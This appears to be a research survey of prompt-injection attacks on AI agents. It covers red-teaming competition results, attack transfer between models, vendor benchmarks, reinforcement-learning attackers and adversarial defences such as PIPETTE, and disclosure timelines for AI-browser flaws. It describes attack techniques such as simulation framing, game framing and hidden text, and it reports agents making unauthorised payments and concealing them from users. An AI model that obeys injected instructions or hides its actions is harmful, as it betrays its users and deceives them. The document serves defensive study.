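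The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude and GPT models did notably better than the rest, including Meta-SecAlign, which was specially trained to resist injections. Dziemian and colleagues report final results for 37 scenarios, excluding four from a trial round. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Opus 4.5 in 13. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, compared with 19,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so participants would probably have beaten it in more scenarios if they had tried as often.

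These rates count only attacks that the agent hid from its user, so they understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 23.7% of the cases where it took it, which implies it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Telling the user about a payment to a stranger is better than hiding it, but it doesn't reverse the payment.

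Successes rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. However, part of this rise may be repetition, because Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates. A participant who changed a few words in a working attack could succeed with it again.

More capable models weren't clearly safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and found a weak correlation (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). More capable models tended to fail slightly less often, but this could easily be chance. With only 13 models, r would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the usual threshold, so the competition could have missed a moderate link.

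Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability for resisting attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within Anthropic's family, the more capable models did better, with rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that such comparisons can help customers choose a model for agents. That seems right for a gap as large as that between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but less so for a gap of half a point.

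There are several reasons to be careful with the ranking. Participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. This probably didn't distort the ranking much, since Gray Swan hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the success rates didn't clearly depend on how many people attacked a model. Thinking is a bigger problem. Gray Swan switched it off on all the models except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the comparison between Opus and Gemini is between a model that wasn't thinking and one that was. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off any extra filters, which means that the rates describe models and not finished products. (Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design.)

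Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the tools. But the rates are averages over everything participants tried, and a skilled attacker can do much better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. That is about nine times the model's Arena rate. With ten attempts the success rate was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%.

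### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They reran these on all 13 models and two others (models without image support skipped the scenarios that needed it). Success depended heavily on which model the attack had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
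|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks transferred well from resistant models to vulnerable ones but poorly in the other direction. Zou and colleagues had found the same tendency in the 2025 challenge, where models from the same developer also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. This asymmetry helps explain why the attacks that AgentVigil found on o3-mini rarely worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since o3-mini had failed more than twice as often in the 2025 challenge.

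Some of this pattern would appear even if the models shared no particular flaw. If models differed only in how strong an attack they could withstand, an attack that beat the strongest model would beat all the others, while one that beat the weakest might be too weak for the rest. The 44% to 81% range fits this fairly well, given that many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model those attacks had beaten before.

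Still, the same text worked on many models built by different companies. Dziemian and colleagues think the strongest attacks exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, which all the models would share. The transfer test can't confirm that explanation. The sample of 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 is also small, and the transfer rates may be inflated because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another.

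A second model from another company adds less protection than it seems to, because an attack that fools a strong model will often also fool a weaker one checking its work. Attacks on weak models transfer poorly to strong ones, which makes some of them safer to publish. Gray Swan released 95 successful attacks on Qwen after finding that none of them worked on any closed model.

The best evidence for a shared weakness is a template that one participant used repeatedly. Dziemian and colleagues represented the meaning of each attack's text as a list of numbers, linked attacks with very similar numbers, and looked for groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group has 63 slightly different attacks, all of which present the exchange as a simulation with invented controls that the agent is supposed to treat as genuine. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The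 next largest group by number of scenarios covers eight.

The 63 attacks can account for at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, so the template didn't work everywhere. But it did work on agents with quite different tasks and tools, built on models from several companies. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped at about the time participants discovered templates that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a reason to limit what agents can do with untrusted content, since training each model separately has left many of them with the same vulnerability.

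### What developers report for newer models

Gray Swan held further Arena rounds in early 2026 and then in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, which develops open models, is co-sponsoring a contest that, unlike the 2025 competitions, tests agents inside the software their makers ship.

Developers now test new models on attacks from such competitions. TechFeed describes a benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work widely. The benchmark replaced ART, whose attacks had worked on nearly every model in nearly every scenario barely a year earlier. Anthropic dropped ART because almost none of its attacks still worked on Claude models.

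Several of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published look comparable but aren't:

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's test in a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | New Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | New Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
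| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | 3.77% | |

Only the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same test. They suggest real progress, since the rate after 15 attempts was nearly two thirds lower for Opus 5. A month before releasing Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, so Opus 5's result isn't a lucky one-off.

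Scores on the new benchmark probably still overstate how resistant the newest models are. Its attacks succeeded against earlier models, and the Arena showed that attacks transfer poorly from weaker models to stronger ones. A model that is more resistant than all its predecessors will therefore do well on these attacks, even if a person who spent a week on the new model could find others that work. Gray Swan also gives each sponsoring company the attacks that succeeded against its own models, which the company can use to improve its next model.

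Results also depend on where the agent works, so a single figure for a model can hide differences between settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 0% of the time in a coding environment, but 78.6% of the time after 200 attempts when the model operated a graphical interface. The Arena's rates varied less, from 2.5% of attempts in coding to 4.8% for agents that call tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 16.2% when it operated a computer, nearly double its 8.9% with ordinary tools.

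The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is impressive, especially because VentureBeat says the attacker adapted in real time in what appears to be an earlier run of the same test. But the headline goes too far, because zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try. The test also used Anthropic's own software, so the result may partly depend on safeguards around the model that another company's agent would lack.

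OpenAI tests its models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026 for the three GPT-5.6 models. Attacks hidden in content that an agent reads had average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. When the attacker was the user, Sol failed only about 0.05% of the time. The gap between the two kinds of attack is much larger than in the 2025 challenge, and the 0.05% figure alone would overstate how safe Sol is as an agent.

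OpenAI's 3.77% shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 0.2%, because the two companies used different attacks and environments. Either rate could change a lot if the companies exchanged tests. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but jailbreaks are a separate problem from prompt injection.

Google has published less. In June 2026, VentureBeat found no figure for prompt injection in Google's safety documents for Gemini 3, although the launch materials described the model as more resistant. The Arena's transfer test gives some outside support for that description, since 16% of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the collection included attacks that had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes the older model look somewhat worse. Google doesn't expect a final fix.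 Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Tests that disagree about the same model

Reflection's report on Beam, the open model it released in November 2026, gives results for Beam and ten other open models on MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn, Reflection's own versions of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Every attack used the same standard AgentDojo message, written as if it came from the user. The attack succeeded against Beam in 3.1% of the 949 MirrorDojo cases and 3.6% of the 560 MirrorDyn cases. Across all 11 models, the attack's success rate on MirrorDojo ranged from 0.0% to 43.4%.

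Reflection then added a short policy to the prompt, telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. Beam's attack success rate fell to 0.3% on MirrorDojo and 0.0% on MirrorDyn. For Inkling 1T, the most vulnerable of the 11 models, the MirrorDojo rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, with no loss of ordinary utility. In 2024, Hines and colleagues found that a similar instruction barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer models seem much better at following such instructions. But Reflection did not adapt the injected message to the policy, and Nasr and colleagues easily beat prompt defences with attacks that adapted to them. Reflection acknowledges this limitation in its own results.

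Reflection also commissioned a test from Gray Swan, which used its adaptive automated attacker, Shade. Individual injection attempts rarely worked on Beam, but with up to 200 attempts per scenario, Shade could find a successful attack in most scenarios. The 2025 challenge showed the same pattern.

Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacks against Claude models, so Reflection AI advises caution in comparing models. It isn't clear which way this would bias the results. The Arena suggests that attacks good enough to beat Claude should work well on weaker models, but attacks tuned closely to one model can miss weaknesses specific to another.

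The highest figure for Beam comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells AI security services. PromptArmor took long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on ones that its own researchers had found in real products. On these, Beam had an attack success rate of 72.9%. Four other open models appear in both sets of tests (assuming that PromptArmor's "Inkling" is Inkling 1T):

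| Model | MirrorDojo | MirrorDyn | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Inkling | 43.4% | 45.4% | 39.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% | 72.9% |

The models' ranking and their rates both differ between the tests. Inkling is by far the worst of the five on Reflection's tests but close to GLM-5.3 on PromptArmor's, where Beam is the worst. The most likely reason is that AgentDojo's standard message has been public since 2024, and many developers have trained their models to ignore it or similar messages.

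FrontierBreach covers 22 models, including the newest from the largest companies. The lowest rate is 2.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, followed by 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5. The highest is 91.4%, for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor reports margins of error of about 2 to 7 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst is far too large to be due to chance.

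These results need the same caution as any vendor's. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it advertises FrontierBreach partly on its high success rates against leading models. If it selected attacks because they worked, the rates will be higher than those for ordinary attacks. The ranking may also depend on which models its researchers had in mind when developing the attacks. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, which a careful customer might not choose.

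Comparisons between models from the same developer are more useful, since the same attacks apply to both. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that Astra improved against injections as well as jailbreaks. xAI's rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. But Moonshot's rate rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so customers can't assume that an upgrade will be safer. Google had the worst performer in the 2025 Arena, but its models now have the two lowest rates.

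Another company's benchmark produced high attack success rates even on models from the developers that usually do best. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of the company StackOne, built AgentRedBench from 215 scenarios involving services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. A language model writes the attacks as the test runs, in subtle scenarios where the user hasn't made clear what the agent is allowed to do. Without a guardrail, eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had attack success rates of between 32% and 81%. In the Arena, no model's rate was above 8.5%, partly because the Arena counted every failed experiment and required concealment. AgentRedBench's scenarios probably also contribute to the difference, because an agent has more trouble recognising an unauthorised action when its user hasn't said what is authorised.

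## Why more successful attacks need not make a better defence

Red teams are people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers use them to improve agents as well as to score them. In adversarial training, a developer collects injections that worked and trains the agent to continue the user's task when it encounters them. StruQ and SecAlign trained on injections from templates, but an automated attacker can supply thousands of stronger ones.

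The assumption behind this practice is that an attacker that breaks more tasks will produce a sturdier agent. When He and colleagues tested this in November 2026, the more successful attacker produced the weaker agent in three of their four comparisons.

### How a model learns to attack

The attackers in that study are language models trained by reinforcement learning. Each model makes many attempts, earns a reward for those that work, and becomes more likely to make similar ones. A fuzzer keeps the texts that work, but this training changes the attacking model, so it can then write an injection for a task it has never seen.

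Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, built an attacker of this kind called RL-Hammer. For each of the attacker's goals, the model writes a group of candidate injections. Software plants each one in a tool's output, runs the target agent, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent took the attacker's action with the right details and 0 if it didn't. Training then compares each candidate with the rest of its group:

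advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one attack in a hypothetical group of ten succeeds, the average score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The success then has an advantage of 3 and each failure has −0.33, so the model becomes much more likely to write texts like the successful one. If all ten fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the group.

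Against a well-defended target, nearly every group of attempts fails at first. Wen and colleagues therefore trained RL-Hammer against an easy target at the same time. PISmith, described in the paper of the same name, instead gives extra weight to rare successes and, while successes are scarce, rewards less predictable wording.

Both tools produce effective attacks. On InjecAgent, the collection of poisoned tool responses, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. In the PISmith paper's tests on the small version of Meta-SecAlign, which used 13 sets of questions and documents, a single injection from PISmith worked 87% of the time on average, and one from RL-Hammer 48%. AgentDojo was harder because the agent has to do more before an attack counts as a success. Single injections from PISmith worked there 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano.

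### One technique in many wordings

The basic reward is the same for a new technique as for one that has already worked, so the safest way for the model to earn more reward is to repeat what works. Training makes that technique more common, so the model tries others less often and they have fewer chances to succeed. Researchers call this mode collapse.

Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer tended to settle on a single pattern for all its goals. In one training run, it put the same few sentences before and after whatever the attacker wanted done, so an attacker could have used that template without the model. Runs with different random starting points settled on different patterns, so there were other techniques that a single run did not find.

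A lack of variety is no drawback for an attacker, who needs only one technique that works. But a defender who trains on the successful attacks may end up with thousands of examples of the same technique.

The natural remedy is to reward the attacker for variety, but then someone has to measure variety. Wen and colleagues tried several measures. One counts overlapping words and phrases. Another turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. A third asks GPT-4o-mini how alike the texts are. Lower scores mean more variety:

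| What the attacker earned extra for | Overlap in wording | Similarity of meaning | Similarity according to GPT-4o-mini | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Different wording | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Different meaning | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| A favourable verdict from GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each reward improved the score it targeted and barely reduced the number of successful attacks. But when Wen and colleagues read the injections, they kept finding the same technique. The attacker rewarded for different wording had changed capital letters and swapped words. The one rewarded for different meaning had put an unrelated question in front of the same core text. GPT-4o-mini, used to measure similarity, scored the resulting texts as almost entirely different.

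These measures compare the whole text, but much of an injection's text has little to do with how it works. He and colleagues point out that names, email addresses and account numbers can dominate the comparison, so two injections that use different techniques for the same goal may look alike.

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured variety of style separately from variety of text. Training raised the success rate of the paper's indirect injections from 2% to 32%. Variety of text barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.21, but variety of style fell from 0.78 to 0.56, which a developer who tracked only the text would have missed. The style figure varied a lot between runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

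### The PIPETTE comparison

He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 560 AgentDyn test cases, each pairing a user task with an injection task. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the cases and RL-Hammer on 33.39%, although PISmith made only half as many attempts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were close, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

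The researchers then used two methods to train each model on each tool's successful injections. In imitation training, the model learns to copy what it did on the same task when there was no attack. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

They tested the resulting agents on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, with three attacks that the training had not used. One was a static attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. The other two were searches that revise an injection up to about 250 times. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best against each agent:

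| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

Only the top row shows a large difference. In the other three rows, the agents differ by one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. If the top row's 19 and 11 out of 40 are treated as independent samples, *z* is about 1.85 and *p* is about 0.065, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

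The samples aren't independent, because both agents faced the same 40 tasks. A better test would count only the tasks on which only one agent failed. If the 11 tasks on which one agent failed were all among the 19 on which the other failed, *p* would be about 0.008. If the agents failed on entirely different tasks, it would be about 0.2. Because He and colleagues give the totals but not the overlap, the true figure could be anywhere in between.

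The agent that resisted better also completed fewer ordinary tasks. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 54.6% of those in AgentDojo, compared with 60.8% after training on PISmith's. An agent that completes fewer of its user's tasks may also complete fewer of an attacker's, which probably explains some of the 20-point gap, though hardly all of it.

He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because prewritten attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. This let them concentrate their attempts on tasks where an attack was known to be possible. The selection doesn't obviously favour either tool, but it means that 47.5% is not an estimate for AgentDojo as a whole. It is also unclear whether models hundreds of times larger would behave the same way.

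The study gives good reason not to assume that a better attacker makes a better defence, though it doesn't establish that it makes a worse one. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith's collection had two thirds more injections than RL-Hammer's and covered twice as many tasks, but training on it brought no clear gain in resistance by either method.

### Did the attackers run out of techniques?

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith's extra successes came from using familiar techniques on more tasks. To check, they needed a measure of variety that ignores wording, so they had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. For example, it might describe how the injected text makes the user's task appear finished.

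They then reduced thousands of these descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques, using a method called dictionary learning. It represents each description as a list of numbers, **x**, and looks for a small set of shared lists, **d₁** … **d₃₂**, such that

**x** ≈ *γ₁***d₁** + *γ₂***d₂** + … + *γ₃₂***d₃₂**

with most of the weights *γ* equal to zero. Each **d** stands for one technique, and an injection can combine several. When a new injection comes along, another language model grades how completely the closest techniques on the list explain it. The score is near 1 for a rewording of something familiar and near 0 for a technique that the list lacks.

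If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, its growing collection should explain unseen attacks increasingly well. RL-Hammer's score on unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising or gradually fell after about 50 of its 250 training steps.

These results support the explanation, but the measure is rough. Adding attacks to a collection can't remove techniques from it, so any fall in PISmith's score as the collection grows must come from the measure itself. He and colleagues suggest that repeated techniques crowd rarer ones off the list. The unseen attacks were all of the same static kind, and nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

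### Rewarding techniques the attacker hasn't used

PIPETTE, the system He and colleagues built, adds a bonus to the attacker's reward:

bonus = *s* × (1 − *E*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and *E* is the score for how well the techniques found so far explain the attack. A successful attack that uses a new technique gets nearly the whole bonus, while one that rewords an old attack gets almost none. Multiplying by *s* means that a failed attack gets no bonus, however original it is. PIPETTE rebuilds its list of techniques every 25 steps and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't get the bonus again by returning to an earlier technique.

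On Qwen3-4B, this attacker broke 70.5% of the training pairs, barely more than PISmith. Yet the strongest unseen attack succeeded on only 8 of the 40 tasks after reinforcement learning on this attacker's injections, compared with 19 after training on PISmith's. The same rough test as before gives *z* of about 2.6 and *p* of about 0.009 for this difference. This is better evidence for the value of variety than the comparison between the two older tools, because here the attackers were about equally successful. In the other three setups, the strongest attack succeeded on 4, 2 and 1 of the 40 tasks, the lowest count in each setup.

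The bonus may not be the only reason PIPETTE's injections were more varied. Its attacker worked on 12 task pairs in each step, while the other two worked on four, which could also have added variety. PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most tasks on both models, so a developer needn't give up successful attacks to get varied ones.

Even with good attacks, adversarial training can also make the agent worse at users' tasks. Imitation training on the older tools' attacks cut Llama's benign utility from 40.2% to about 16%. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its all-or-nothing reward doesn't distinguish between failures that need opposite corrections. An agent that ignores the injection but stops halfway through the user's task gets a reward of 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker.

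PIPETTE therefore trains the agent to reason through two checks before it acts. It asks whether the latest tool output tries to redirect the task, and whether every planned tool call serves something the user asked for. PIPETTE also rewards individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, and can work out how likely the agent would be to produce each token if it had a note telling it to ignore that text, or a note telling it to obey:

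token reward = log [ *P*(token, told to ignore) / *P*(token, told to obey) ]

The reward is positive for tokens that belong to the user's task and negative for tokens that belong to the attacker's. Once in use, the agent has no labels showing which task a token belongs to.

The full system did well against the two searches, which He and colleagues ran on the same 40 tasks:

| Model | Defence | ASR, tree search | ASR, genetic search | Benign utility |
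|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE had the lowest attack success rate on every model, and it kept benign utility above the original model's or within about a percentage point of it. But on Qwen3.6-27B, utility under attack fell from 97.5% to 90.0% with the genetic search and to 87.5% with the tree search.

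These searches were iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive, since their instructions contained nothing about PIPETTE. They also relied on a small attacking model. *PISmith* shows how much the attacker can matter. On InjecAgent, the same kind of tree search beat the small Meta-SecAlign only 3% of the time, while single injections from the trained PISmith attacker succeeded 99% of the time. The obvious next test is to train a new attacker against an agent that PIPETTE has already hardened. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their single round of attack and defence can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent.

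### Adversarial training at Google and OpenAI

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, published in May 2025, describes Google's adversarial training. Google's engineers prepared realistic scenarios, used automated attacks to generate injections for them, and trained Gemini to give the response that served the user. This reduced the attack success rate by about 47% on average. For attacks written in advance, the rate fell from 92% to 18%.

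However, the same attack algorithms supplied both the training examples and the tests. Any technique those algorithms never produced was missing from both, so the figures don't measure how Gemini would handle it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the generation that received this training, still did badly against Nasr and colleagues' search and in the 2025 Arena. The training may have helped, but nobody outside Google could check by testing the same model without it.

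By April 2026, Google had a more elaborate process. Gavish describes a catalogue of attacks from staff, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports. Google checks each new attack for duplicates, records its technique, and generates synthetic variants for training and validation. If variants of one attack end up in both sets, they can inflate the validation results, as random splits did for Fomin's detector. Google could instead withhold a whole technique from training, since it already records the technique behind each attack. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no figure.

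OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in its Atlas browser. Before committing to an injection, the attacker can try it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The attacker's target keeps changing because OpenAI continually trains new versions of the agent, giving priority to attacks that still work.

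That priority should partly counter mode collapse, because once the agent resists a technique, rewordings of it stop working and drop out of the training. OpenAI says the attacker found techniques that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, but the post gives no attack success rates from before and after the training.

*PISmith* describes a later OpenAI system, GPT-Red, in which the attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time, so the attacker has to find new weaknesses as the defenders improve. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as some of its largest runs of post-training, the later stage of a model's training, and used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reports that, on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol had one sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

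Much else can change between two models in four months, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement. The benchmark also covers direct attacks, and in OpenAI's tests Sol failed far more often against indirect injections. The success rate of techniques that OpenAI kept out of GPT-Red's training would be better evidence of how Sol handles new attacks.

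## Attacks on shipped products and the speed of repair

OpenAI and Google privately attack their own agents and retrain them. Outside researchers attack the released products, and when an attack works, users' safety depends partly on how soon the vendor fixes the flaw. The dates in published reports are stronger evidence that first fixes are incomplete than that vendors are slow, although the reports often give the impression of slowness.

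### From a test account to publication

Outside researchers normally work on their own accounts because they have to show that harm is possible without causing any. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested 63 email applications using mailboxes filled with invented messages, and had the agents send any "stolen" data to accounts the researchers controlled. When the browser-security company LayerX tested whether AI browsers would give away login details, it used a plain text file in a controlled test environment.

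The researchers then report the flaw privately, through a security contact or a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports. In triage, the vendor's staff try to reproduce the attack, check whether someone has already reported it, and decide how serious it is and whether it falls within the programme's scope. An accepted flaw may get a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Researchers usually give the vendor a set period to repair the flaw before they publish. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in a survey of ordinary software flaws also titled *SoK*, put the common period at 90 days.

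Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% gave researchers no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of those policies, 65% gave a timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31% of policies that didn't mention AI. A response timeline doesn't commit a vendor to repairing the flaw, and the study didn't check whether vendors follow their policies.

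Publishing a flaw warns users but can also help attackers, so researchers withhold some details. Wu and colleagues left out the vendors' names and the CVE numbers because the flaws were still unfixed. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes working attacks on AI browsers without naming any product, because the affected vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Cases like these cannot go on a public list of products and repair dates.

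### What counts as a response

Response time, strictly defined, runs from the report of an attack to a repair that someone has confirmed to work. Vendors and journalists sometimes measure only until the vendor acknowledges the report or ships a first patch, which can make the response seem much faster.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, give unusually full dates for a flaw in Comet, the AI browser made by Perplexity. Comet could follow instructions hidden in a web page that its user had asked it to summarise. (Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.)

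| Event | Date in 2025 | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| Brave reports the flaw | 25 July | 0 |
| Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix | 27 July | 2 |
| Brave finds the fix incomplete | 28 July | 3 |
| Brave tests again, and the flaw appears to be gone | 13 August | 19 |
| Brave publishes | 20 August | 26 |
| Brave finds the flaw only partly repaired and reports it again | After publication | More than 26 |

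Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and made a first fix in two days, which is fast, but it took 19 days to reach a repair that looked complete. By the strict definition, it still had not responded when Chaikin and Sahib added their last update.

An agent can resist an attack on one run and obey it on the next, so it is easy to see how Brave mistakenly gave the all-clear on 13 August. Suppose a patch cuts an attack's success rate to 5%. If a tester retried the attack ten times independently, all ten attempts would fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the tester would then conclude that the patch worked.

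A retest also has to cover more than the original attack text. A vendor can block one example by filtering its wording, but a reworded attack may still get through. To block the technique itself, the vendor has to stop other attacks that use it, including ones nobody has written yet. A reporter who reruns only the original demonstration can't tell which of these repairs the vendor made.

Two months later, Brave found that Comet also followed nearly invisible text in screenshots. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib attribute this to the same failure as before, the lack of a clear boundary between what the user asks and what a web page contains. Perplexity's repair time depends on whether the two attack routes count as separate flaws, each timed from its own report, or as one flaw with a shared cause, which was still open 68 days after the first report.

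A programmer can remove the cause of many ordinary bugs with a few lines of code. The nearest equivalent for a model is adversarial training, which makes an attack technique work less often but doesn't rule it out. A vendor can also change the surrounding system so that a successful injection does less damage. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers ask the user before any sensitive action and keep the agent separate from ordinary browsing.

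### The cases with published dates

Besides Brave's reports, three sets of findings from 2026 have usable dates. LayerX tested six products with a trick it calls BioShocking, which presents the attack as a game where normal rules don't apply. The findings became public in June 2026, when Mascellino (2026) covered them in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The Hacker News (2026) described a flaw that Manifold Security had found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. In August, Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), about xAI's chatbot.

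| Product | Kind of trick | Reported | Published | Vendor's answer | Repair status at the last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Hidden text in a page | 25 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | First fix after two days | Partly repaired |
| Fellou | Visible text in a page | 20 August 2025 | 21 October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Comet | Faint text in a screenshot | 1 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
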